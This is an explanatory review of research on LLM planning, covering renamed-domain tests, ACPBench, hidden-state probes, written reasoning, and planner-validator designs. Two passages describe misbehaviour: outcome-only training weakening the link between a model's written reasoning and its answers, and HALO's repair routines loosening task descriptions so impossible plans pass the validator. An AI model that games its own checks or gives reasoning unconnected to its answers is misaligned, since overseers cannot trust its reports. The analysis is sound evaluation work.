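| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |

Every set removes the original words, but accuracy in the renamed rows ranges from 5% to 65%, so losing those words can't be the whole problem. Misleading names lowered accuracy further. QwQ solved 29% of the puzzles with the made-up words in the fifth row, which neither help nor mislead, but 5% with gardening words. Accuracy was almost as low with the "release, grasp" set, which nearly reverses the real meanings by using "release" for picking up a block.

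Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that the usual meanings of the new names are hardest to ignore when the names all come from one coherent subject. The results for the gardening and courtroom sets fit this, though a cooking set scored 27%. Some of the higher-scoring sets may also contain accidental hints. In the "whisper, banish" set, for example, a block with nothing on top of it is "unburdened" and an empty hand is "hollow".

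QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld from the random strings in the second row, which are supposed to be the purest test of planning without familiar words. It needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical successes under other names. The researchers infer that some version of the obfuscated puzzle was in its training data.

The length of a model's reasoning roughly measures the reading burden. QwQ used an average of 3,633 tokens on the ordinary puzzles and 16,186 on the "attack, feast" version. The experiment cut it off at 24,576, so some of its failures may have been unfinished attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much more on the obfuscated competition tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens. *EvoPlan* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model proposes and repairs plans, reports that deceptive names lengthened Qwen3-32B's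 reasoning and that the model needed a larger token allowance to beat an earlier system's 70%. If a larger allowance recovers part of the lost performance, that part of the loss did not come from a complete inability to plan without the original names.

Even if renaming makes each step only slightly harder, accuracy can drop sharply on long plans, because small chances of error add up over many steps. The size of the drop is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relied on names, unless the plans are short.

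Some failures are unrelated to planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces a Gemini 1.5 Pro response to Mystery Blocksworld that a safety filter had stopped, with a medium rating for dangerous content. The puzzle's references to attacks and pain presumably triggered the filter.

Familiar names can also hurt performance. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write a Python program that could solve any task in a domain. The programs sometimes solved more tasks when the domain used labels like "p2" and "o1" instead of words like "at" and "dog". The surrounding software allowed only actions that were possible at the time, so the model needed a good general strategy but didn't have to track every precondition itself. Short labels are also normal in code, which may have made them easier to work with than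 the long strings in other tests. Chen, Zenn and colleagues say the finding needs more experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can plan only by following the meanings of words.

A model can rely on names and still reason about structure. A good chess player would play worse if the rooks looked like bishops, but would still be working out moves from the rules. The tasks a model solves after renaming are therefore more informative than the ones it no longer solves. GPT-4 solved almost none, so there was little evidence that it used anything beyond the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360, including 134 in domains it gave no sign of recognising, and everyday associations with the original words cannot explain those plans.

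A useful companion test would keep the familiar names and change the rules. In the two-truck task, a new precondition could require someone to close a truck's doors before it drives. The task would be just as easy to read, but a model that followed the usual "load, drive, unload" script would leave the doors open, and its plan would fail at D1.

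## Separate skills, hidden states and written reasoning

If a plan fails because truck 1 drove off with its doors open, the model may have overlooked the rule about doors, or it may have known the rule and lost track of whether the doors were shut. The failed plan looks the same either way. Several benchmarks therefore test separately whether a model can tell which actions are possible now, what an action changes, and whether a fact can ever become true.

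### Eight questions about a planning task

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight tasks and includes ten questions per task in each of 13 PDDL domains, 1,040 in all. The table shows what each task requires, a correct answer for the two trucks, and the share of questions that each of two OpenAI models from 2024 answered correctly.

| Task | What the model must give | Answer for the two trucks | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
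|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Every action possible now | L1, L2, D1 and D2 | 25% | 44% |
| Progression | Every fact that an action changes | After L1, package 1 is in truck 1 and no longer at the depot | 78% | 89% |
| Reachability | A fact that can never become true, or "none" | Package 1 is at the airport | 32% | 66% |
| Action reachability | An action that can never become possible, or "none" | None | 1% | 12% |
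| Validation | The position of the first impossible action | 2, for D1 L1 U1 L2 D2 U2 | 62% | 26% |
| Justification | The plan without one or two needless steps | Drop the last step, if truck 1 ends by driving home | 54% | 46% |
| Landmarks | A fact that every valid plan must make true on the way | Package 1 is in truck 1 | 29% | 56% |
| Next action | An action that brings the goal one step closer | L1 or L2 | 55% | 80% |

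Applicability and progression need only the current state and the action descriptions. Reachability can require a search through an enormous number of states, so the checking program runs a planner on any answer it has not already stored. To check a landmark, for example, it looks for a valid plan that never makes the proposed fact true.

Some of the low scores come from strict marking. A single missing or invented action earns zero on applicability, and with partial credit o1-preview would have scored 57%. The model chose a good next action far more often than it listed all the possible ones, so a good choice doesn't seem to require a complete list. On validation, 86% of its wrong answers were off by one step. Its answers were therefore correct or off by one step about 90% of the time, which means it had more trouble counting steps than finding the fault.

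Action reachability, which concerns whether an action can ever become possible, was hard for every model, and the best score was 13%. An action is possible only if all its preconditions hold in the same state. For example, a package can't be in a truck and at the harbour at once, so an action that requires both can never happen. Of its 16 correct answers, o1-preview answered "none" in nine and noted in four that a block cannot be placed on or taken off itself.

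Kokel and colleagues conclude that even reasoning models still need much improvement. But they limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output, which is very little for a model that reasons at length. The limit may well have cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which scored lower than DeepSeek V3, the same company's non-reasoning model, on six of the eight tasks.

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested state tracking over longer action sequences, with questions about what is true after 1, 10 or 19 actions in eight domains. Accuracy fell as the sequences grew. On average, the models were right 74% of the time about facts concerning one object, 66% about the whole state and 59% about which actions could be carried out. Guessing probably raised these averages, since 63% of the test questions had true-or-false answers. On questions with numerical answers, such as how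 many actions are possible now, average accuracy fell to 33%.

The hardest questions involved indirect effects, which follow from the rules but don't appear in the action's description. For example, if the rules define a block as clear when nothing is on top of it, stacking another block on it makes it no longer clear, even if the description of stacking doesn't mention this. GPT-4o answered none of these questions correctly, and o1-preview answered 18% correctly.

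The decline with length is consistent with occasional errors in state tracking, but it doesn't show where the errors occur, because each question combines a whole sequence of actions with another problem to solve. Kokel and colleagues make this criticism and also object to the use of a language model to grade the free-form answers.

### Two abilities that both have to succeed

The uneven scores on ACPBench Hard could mean that some tasks are harder than others, or that the tasks require different abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested these possibilities in July 2026 with 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, none larger than 27 billion parameters. The models answered all 1,040 questions either immediately, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept files of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. The researchers excluded a few agent runs that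 did not work.

Their analysis borrows from educational testing. It treats each combination of model and method as a pupil with two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gives each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose a model's ability θ₁ is 2 above b₁ and its ability θ₂ is 1 below b₂. Its chance of success is σ(2) × σ(−1) = 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24. Raising θ₁ by another 2 increases this only to 0.98 × 0.27 = 0.26, while raising θ₂ by 2 increases it to 0.88 × 0.73 = 0.64. A rival formula adds the two margins before applying σ, so the chance would start at σ(2 − 1) = 0.73 and rise to σ(3) = 0.95 whichever ability improved by 2.

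The product formula predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for both the rival formula and a single ability. The gain is modest, and the comparison used only 27 combinations of model and method from an earlier round. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's division into tasks may have contributed to the result.

Applicability, progression and validation depended mainly on θ₁, labeled operational reasoning. Reachability, landmarks and action reachability depended mainly on θ₂, labeled structural enumeration. The next table shows how the estimated abilities changed with model size and method.

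| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Written reasoning instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Agent with files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models could still score better on structural enumeration tasks despite the flat result for that ability. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% on reachability and 54% on landmarks, about twice the 29% average across models on each task. The formula can attribute that improvement to operational reasoning because every question requires some of both abilities. Nearly every model scored close to zero on action reachability, so a small improvement would hardly show there.

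Huang and colleagues' finding is good evidence about small open models but weak evidence of how a frontier model would do. They did not test the strongest models of 2026, and they say that different abilities could emerge at larger scales. Among larger commercial models, o1-preview scored twice as high as GPT-4o on reachability, which is another reason for caution.

Models were much better at recognising an impossible action than at producing one. With written reasoning, they averaged 69% on action reachability when choosing from four options (guessing would give 25%) and 3% when they had to supply the answer.

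To test whether the search itself was the obstacle, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a computed list of everything that could become true or possible. Its score rose from 55% to 70% on reachability, but only from 7% to 10% on action reachability, and it fell from 54% to 52% on landmarks. Producing the list was therefore a large part of the difficulty in one of the three tasks. A list that covered about half of the possibilities lowered the reachability score to 37%, probably because the model assumed that anything missing from the list was impossible. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35%, mostly because the program described the task wrongly.

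A model can plan without being good at these questions, because a plan needs only one route to the goal, while showing that a fact is unreachable means ruling out every route. The weakness matters more when a wrong move cannot be undone, as in the dead ends of Sokoban, or when truck 1 leaves without its package and cannot return.

### What a probe can find in the hidden states

As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called hidden states, that it uses to produce its next word. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from those numbers. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements of the same answers were right 50% of the time.

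They also report that only the probe was right in 32% of cases and both were wrong in 18%. The other two figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

Huang and colleagues call the 32% "externalization failures" because the model's hidden states contained information that its output did not express. Their clearest example is progression, where probe accuracy was 88% and these failures occurred in 45% of cases. For landmarks and action reachability, probe accuracy was only about 58%, which suggests that the hidden states contained less information to express.

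The table can also be read as evidence that what the probe detected had almost no connection with the models' answers. The models judged correctly in 52% of the cases where the probe was right and 47% of those where it was wrong.

This can happen because the probe learns from correct labels that the model never receives, and it can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with those labels. For example, a wrong list of effects might mention a truck that the action doesn't involve. The hidden states would reflect this mismatch, and the probe could learn that mismatched names usually mean a wrong answer. It would then score well even if the model never compared the list with the action's effects. To show that the model uses the information, researchers would have to alter that part of the hidden state and see whether the model's answer or plan changes.

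Huang and colleagues ran a weaker check. They expected the list of reachable facts to help most where both the probe and the model had failed, because the information seemed to be missing there. The list corrected 14.3% of those questions and 12.2% of the questions where only the model had failed, which is no real difference. The probe's result therefore did not indicate what kind of help a model needed.

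The models' 50% may also understate what they could express, because average scores on yes-or-no versions of six of the tasks ranged from 63% to 85% in a separate comparison. All of these results concern judging an answer that somebody else supplied, so the probes do not show whether a model uses an internal record of the state while it writes a plan.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than hidden states, but it may also have little to do with how a model reaches its answer. Lal and colleagues asked GPT-4o their questions about recipe steps in three ways. The "dependent" and "independent" columns show the share of each kind of question that GPT-4o answered correctly.

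| What GPT-4o wrote | Dependent | Independent | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 92% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 98% | 32% | 0.60 |
| Answer, then explanation | 86% | 57% | 0.70 |

Lal and colleagues were surprised that answering first worked better, since a model that reasons first can use its reasoning in its answer. The rise from 0.49 to 0.70 when the model was asked to explain its answer afterwards is stranger. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, and the gain must have come from the request for an explanation. The wording of that request may have mattered, because their examples begin "Explain why or why not", which presents "no" as a real possibility, and GPT-4o's main fault was saying yes too often.

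When the model reasoned before answering, that fault was nearly as bad as when it gave only an answer. Lal and colleagues found that many explanations were empty, for instance stating that two steps were independent without saying why. Others got the condition of an ingredient wrong. One justified an answer about lentil soup by saying that the eggplant had to be cooked before blending.

This result comes from one 2024 model with ordinary prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview, which generates reasoning before it answers, did better on the same questions. The comparison shows that an answer doesn't necessarily come from the explanation given with it, but it doesn't show that reasoning before answering is useless.

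### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested the content of written reasoning more directly by training models on reasoning from a different problem. They trained small transformers (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write a search record before the solution.

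The records came from A*, a standard search algorithm that always picks the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Each line records that A* has added a cell to its list of cells to explore or finished with it, so a program can check every line against the maze. For the corrupted version, the researchers shuffled the records among the problems, so each maze kept its correct solution but came with the record of a search through another maze.

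Each model trained on 500,000 examples. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes for which it wrote a valid path.

| Training mazes | Search records in training | Tested on corridor mazes | Tested on scattered walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | None | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Corridors | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% |
| Scattered walls | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% |
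| Scattered walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search record for the maze they were given, yet they did at least as well as those trained on correct records. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues infer that the records have to be consistent in form but need not be correct. They got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a pre-trained language model.

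They also report a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid records, but their figures for the models trained on correct records suggest otherwise. On corridor mazes, 97.7% of the correct solutions came with a valid record. The checking program rejects any record that does not lead to the path the model gave, so a valid record always means a valid path. This implies that when the record was invalid, the solution was correct only about 8% of the time on corridor mazes and about 20% for scattered walls. These models therefore seem to have relied on their records.

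That changed when the researchers trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final path. On scattered walls, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct solutions with valid records fell from 81% to 43%. By then, about 82% of the answers that followed an invalid record were correct. Training that rewards only results, which is common for large reasoning models, can therefore weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answer.

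Two things could explain why irrelevant records help. The records may give the model extra room for computation, as Alur and colleagues suggested for blank tokens. They may also teach it which cells are neighbours and how distances add up, since a record from any maze contains far more of this information than a solution alone. Training a model with the records replaced by the same number of blank tokens would help to distinguish these explanations.

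*Position* (2025) uses the maze results to argue that people should stop calling such text "thinking". It comes from the same line of work and relies on the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

Larger pre-trained models respond to the content of the text before their answer. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a false list of reachable facts, its reachability score fell by 23 points compared with no list, whereas irrelevant filler of the same length made no difference. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because this list was in the prompt rather than written by the model. A closer test would be to change one line in a model's own notes, such as where truck 1 is after D1, and check whether the rest of the plan changes to match.

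### Training models to check each step

If the content of written reasoning matters, training a model to write correct checks of preconditions and effects should improve its plans. Verma, La and colleagues (2025) report large gains from this training in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*. They first trained a model on valid and invalid plans with explanations of why each action was or wasn't possible. The model then wrote plans, giving the state before and after each action, and VAL checked every step. There were up to 15 rounds of feedback, each followed by one update to improve the written steps and another to improve the final plan. The model received no feedback in the final test.

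The table shows how many of 100 test tasks per domain Llama 3 8B solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 1 | 11 |
| Explained plans only | 78 | 32 | 23 |
| Checked steps only | 72 | 17 | 45 |
| Both, with VAL reporting only valid or invalid | 89 | 49 | 72 |
| Both, with VAL reporting what was wrong | 94 | 64 | 79 |

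Verma and colleagues present this as a reply to Stechly and colleagues (2024), who argued that written reasoning is unsuitable for planning. The gains are too large to be noise. The benefit of telling the model exactly what was wrong is less certain, because with 100 tasks chance could easily produce every difference except the 15-point one on Mystery Blocksworld. Verma and colleagues report similar gains for GPT-4, but these are harder to interpret because the method updates a model's parameters and OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's. They say only that access was limited.

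The main text says the test covers new domains and problems, but doesn't make clear whether training left out any of the three domains in the table. This matters most for Mystery Blocksworld. If the model had trained on tasks with the same deceptive names, it would have learned "feast" as a word for unstacking a block, and the 64% result would be weak evidence of whether it can plan without familiar words.

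Verma and colleagues argue that checking steps with VAL protects their method against reasoning that looks plausible but contradicts itself. VAL can confirm that a written step is correct, but not that the model used it to choose the next action. Training the same model on correct plans with swapped checks, as in the maze experiment, would show how much of the gain depends on what the checks contain.

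*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also gives feedback on individual steps. It uses 11 PDDL domains to build training data in which an action with an unmet precondition earns a reward of zero. The reward depends on whether the action is possible in the current state, so it avoids the problem with rewarding a plan for sharing a run of actions with a reference.

Such gains also may not carry over to unfamiliar domains. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn found that models fine-tuned only on example plans did poorly on tasks unlike those in the training data.

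## What the tests imply for relying on a model's plans

Whether a model reasons about a plan is a separate question from whether the plan is safe to use. Reciting "load, drive, unload" works as long as every package starts at the depot, and a model that derives every step can still get a truck's location wrong in a long plan.

For familiar tasks, a track record is more useful than a theory of how the model works. If a model has written 1,000 valid plans in a row for a depot's ordinary tasks, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. That record can't be used to predict how well the model will plan under unusual conditions, such as when a package is already aboard or a road is closed. Evidence about whether the model reasons matters in those cases because it bears on how well the model will handle tasks unlike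 those already tried.

Few users have such a record, so they look to published success rates, and those can differ enormously for the same model.

### Why two 2026 evaluations disagree

Armony and colleagues found that the three strongest models they tested scored 46% to 54% on small tasks, and concluded that a classical planner is still necessary. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched competition-winning planners on much larger tasks. Armony and colleagues took their Blocksworld tasks from PlanBench, a 2023 collection in which no task has more than five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld tasks with up to 477.

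Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only one of the eight models in Armony and colleagues' 2026 test that also appears in the other evaluation, so comparing its results in the two is the best way to look for the cause. The figures from Armony and colleagues' test weight its five task sets equally.

| Evaluation | How the model received the task | Valid plans from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues (large tasks) | PDDL | 68% |
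| Corrêa and colleagues (large tasks) | PDDL with random names | 64% |
| Armony and colleagues (small tasks) | PDDL, one example | 85% |
| Armony and colleagues (small tasks) | English, with states written out | 65% |
| Armony and colleagues (small tasks) | English, one example | 30% |
| Armony and colleagues (small tasks) | English, no example | 8% |

With PDDL, the two evaluations agree fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% or 100% of the tasks in four of the five small sets. It solved only 28% in the fifth, three-block Blocksworld, which is hard to explain because it solved every task in the harder Blocksworld set. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the three English prompts, which make up three quarters of the test.

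It is unclear whether the model understood the English tasks poorly or the software misread its English answers. Corrêa and colleagues ask for formal action names and pass the plan to VAL, a plan validator. Armony and colleagues first use fixed rules to convert English sentences into formal actions. Models from three companies got identical scores on one set of English prompts, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the software.

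The other differences explain less:

- **Missing answers.** Armony and colleagues discarded about a third of the expected plans, while Corrêa and colleagues counted every unsolved task as a failure. This raises the scores of Armony and colleagues, so it cannot explain why they are lower. On Elevator, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% overall despite solving nothing with one of the four prompts. That prompt must have supplied only about 3% of the plans counted. With missing plans treated as failures, the score would be 75% at most.
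- **Reasoning budget.** Armony and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per task and capped the length of reasoning only for the small open models. They discarded answers that ran out of time, so a shortage of time would show up as missing plans and not as wrong ones.
- **Choice of models.** Four of their eight models are small and solved between 5% and 11% of tasks. These pull down the overall average, but the leading models still solved only about half.
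- **Prompt.** Corrêa and colleagues added a checklist reminding the model that every action must be possible when its turn comes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly perfectly on most of the small PDDL tasks with a different prompt, so the checklist has little left to explain.

The two evaluations also compare models against different baselines. In one, the planner Fast Downward solved all the small tasks, so any failure by a model looks bad. In the other, the best planner solved only 65% of the large tasks, so a model's 68% looks impressive.

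An experiment could settle the main question by giving one model the same tasks in four versions, with the task in PDDL or English and the answer in PDDL or English. A program would generate the English from the PDDL, so that both contain the same facts. Before testing the model, the researchers would check that the software that reads the answers accepts all of a set of known valid plans written in English. If the model does well with English tasks and PDDL answers, the software was failing to recognize valid plans, but if it does badly, the model is failing to extract the task from the English. Before running the experiment, someone could read a few dozen of the English answers that failed at the first action, which would take less work.

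### Putting a checker between the model and the user

Even on the more favourable figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner, failed on 126. But when a classical planner fails, it returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a long, confidently worded plan that fails at step 40. Someone who uses that plan without checking it will find the error only while carrying it out.

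Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to avoid this in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In their design, a language model generates a plan, and programs called critics accept or reject it. Hard critics test correctness, as VAL does. Soft critics, which may be language models, assess qualities such as style or fit with the user's preferences. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the model generates another plan.

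Suppose the model's first plan for the two trucks is D1 L1 U1 L2 D2 U2. It goes through the loop as follows:

1. VAL carries out D1, which moves truck 1 to the harbour. It then rejects L1, because truck 1 is no longer at the depot.
2. The controller can tell the model only that the plan failed, or it can name the first error or list every error found. A more elaborate critic could suggest putting L1 first. Here, the controller reports that L1 fails at step 2 because truck 1 is not at the depot.
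3. The model answers with L1 D1 U1 L2 D2. Every action now works, but VAL finds that package 2 is not at the airport.
4. The controller reports the missing goal. The model adds U2, VAL accepts the plan, and the user sees it for the first time.

Only VAL protects the user from wrong plans. If the system's hard critics are sound, the system is sound, however the model arrives at its proposals. Finding a plan still depends on the model, because VAL can reject a plan but can't produce one. If the model proposes only wrong plans, the user gets no plan, which is usually much less harmful than getting a wrong one.

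Success in such a loop is weak evidence of reasoning, especially on small tasks. A program that shuffled the six actions at random would produce a valid plan one time in 36, so it would have a 34% chance of passing within 15 attempts. With ten trucks on the same pattern, only about one shuffle in 60 million would work, so the proposals would have to be much better than random to pass.

GPT-4 solved 70% of Logistics problems when given up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL. The same feedback fixed most of its failed Blocksworld plans, but few of those in the version with deceptive names. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in producing plausible candidate plans for that version. They also report that GPT-4 was poor at checking its own answers. Self-checking lowered its score on a task that required colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points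 matched, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

In this design, an expert approves the description of the actions only once per domain, and the user clarifies the goal only once per task. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it takes too much of their time, and because a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it without noticing, much as the horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by watching its questioner.

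### Handing the search to another program

In another design, the language model translates the user's request into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. *Training the Orchestrator* describes HALO, a 2026 system of this kind. A language model drafts the PDDL files, Fast Downward looks for a plan and VAL checks it. If something fails, the system picks one of 21 routines to repair the files or the plan, then tries again. The researchers compared two commercial models with a small model they had trained to choose the repairs. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task of choosing the repairs.

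| Tasks | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench | 91.6%, $0.18 | 97.8%, $0.06 | 94.9%, $0.004 |
| Natural Plan (calendars, meetings and trips) | 51.5%, $0.22 | 91.7%, $0.08 | 88.8%, $0.004 |
| Other classical tasks | 93.0%, $0.18 | 93.0%, $0.06 (some of the tasks only) | 95.8%, $0.004 |

The dollar figures exclude the repair routines, many of which also call a language model, so the full cost is higher. The success rates should also be read with caution, because a task counts as solved when the plan passes VAL, which checks it against PDDL files that the system itself wrote and repaired.

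*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) found that language models succeeded more often at writing plans than at translating the same English problems into a structured description that a planner could use. The study tested nine open models on 2,296 simple office-style workflows, in which each action needs some pieces of information and produces others. The descriptions were in English and used neutral labels such as "a_1" for the actions. The best model wrote valid plans for 86% of the solvable problems and the shortest possible plan for 69%.

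One likely reason is that a description has to get every action and variable right, including those the plan never uses. Kang concludes that splitting a task into unnecessary stages may hurt performance. This is consistent with HALO's high scores, because HALO needs only a description that yields a passing plan, whereas Kang generated the English from a formal description and so had a correct translation to compare against. Kang's workflows are also easier than the two trucks in one respect, because information that becomes known stays known. No action can undo what another needs, the way D1 undoes what L1 needs.

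A model can also write one program to solve every task in a domain. The model writes it only once, and people can test it on many tasks before relying on it. But if the model misreads the domain, the error affects every task. For example, DeepSeek-R1's programs for Obadinma and Zhu's door task almost always failed when the task used strange names.

A safer variant is for the model to write only a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa et al., 2025) takes this approach. An ordinary search program uses the estimates to choose which states to explore first, and checks every precondition itself. A bad heuristic can therefore make the search slow or unsuccessful, but it can't put an impossible action in the plan.

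### Computing costs

When PDDL files already exist, a classical planner needs far less memory, energy and time than a language model. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison run on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solve a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues put the difference in energy and time at several orders of magnitude, even where the models solve as many tasks as the planners.

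*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* reports average times of 14 to 160 seconds per task for nine models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1, which tied for the highest success rate at 63.4%, averaged 141 seconds. Fast Downward had up to 600 seconds and failed on two of the 93 tasks.

These comparisons leave out the work of writing the PDDL. A company that plans similar deliveries every day can spread that work over thousands of tasks. For a single conference trip, it may be more expensive than the computing. Kang adds that business systems can involve thousands of services, which makes it hard for planners to find the best workflow in a reasonable time.

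Checking any plan, by contrast, takes little computation. VAL can check even the longest valid plan in Corrêa and colleagues' results, a 1,729-step elevator plan from GPT-5, in one pass without search. When the files VAL needs are available, there is little reason to use a model's plan unchecked.

### What a validator cannot catch

VAL guarantees only that a plan works in the world the files describe. If the drive action doesn't require the doors to be shut, VAL will accept a plan in which truck 1 leaves with its doors open. If the files list a road that closed last week, VAL will accept a plan that uses it. A classical planner working from the same files would make the same mistakes, so replacing the language model with one would not help.

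Automatic repair makes this worse when the system can edit the description. One of HALO's routines adds starting facts that it infers from the user's text. Another loosens the types of object that a fact can apply to, so that unmet preconditions become satisfied. Suppose a user mentions that the airport road is closed, and the first draft of the description correctly omits it, so the planner finds no plan. A repair routine could treat the omission as an error and add the road. VAL would then approve an impossible delivery, and HALO's success rate would include it.

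The goal can also be wrong. "Package 2 is at the airport" is satisfied whether the package arrives before or after its flight. Kambhampati and colleagues' framework can include a critic that checks arrival times, but only if somebody thinks to add one. For a travel-planning test, they had a language model list the critics needed, with light human supervision. This may help people notice omissions, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

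*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) gives a travel example in which a classical planner decides which bookings to make and in what order, and a language model makes each one. The planner's files cover places and means of transport but may leave out the total budget or the hotel's check-in time. A booking can therefore succeed and still ruin the trip, for example by using up the money needed for the hotel. Daneshi and colleagues distinguish such errors from failed bookings, which the system can retry.

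Daneshi and colleagues' system looks for conflicts after every booking, updates the planner's files when it finds one, and makes a new plan. This can catch problems that no check of the original plan would reveal. But the system gets some of its information about the state of the world from language models, and Daneshi and colleagues acknowledge that this information can be wrong. VAL would then check the new plan against a false starting state.

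People can test a description much as they test a plan. A dispatcher could write a few plans that would certainly work and a few that certainly wouldn't, such as one that involves driving with the doors open, and check that VAL accepts the first group and rejects the second. If VAL accepts an impossible plan, the description is missing a rule. The dispatcher needs to know something about the depot but doesn't need to know PDDL, provided that a program translates the plans.

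### When no validator exists

Recipes and many office procedures have no formal description, so VAL can't check them. The order tests can still reveal some mistakes without a known correct answer. If a model says that approval must come before payment but denies that payment must come after approval, one of its answers is wrong. Someone who knows the procedure can then check the order of those two steps.

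Agreement between a model's paired answers is much less informative than a contradiction. On CaT-Bench, GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 20% of pairs when it gave only an answer. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so these pairs account for wrong answers to about 10% of the questions, but GPT-4o was wrong on 44.5%. The consistency check would therefore have exposed fewer than a quarter of its mistakes. Most were in consistent pairs because the model tended to answer "yes".

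When someone rearranges a procedure, wrongly treating steps as independent can ruin the result. Wrongly treating them as dependent only wastes time, since two people wait for each other when they could work in parallel. Asking GPT-4o for explanations greatly improved its F1, but the share of real dependencies it missed rose from 8% to 14%, so the higher-scoring version would have been riskier to rely on for reordering steps.

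A cautious user can keep the plan's written order by default and ask the model only about changes that would save time. Contradictory answers are a reason not to make the change. Even if the answers are consistent, somebody who knows the work still has to decide, because a model can make the same mistake in both wordings and both orders.

Some office procedures can have a validator. Kang's workflows specify what information each action needs and produces, so a program can check the order of the actions. A company could do the same for its payments by recording that a payment needs an approval number and that only the approval step produces one. The program would then reject any plan that puts payment before approval.
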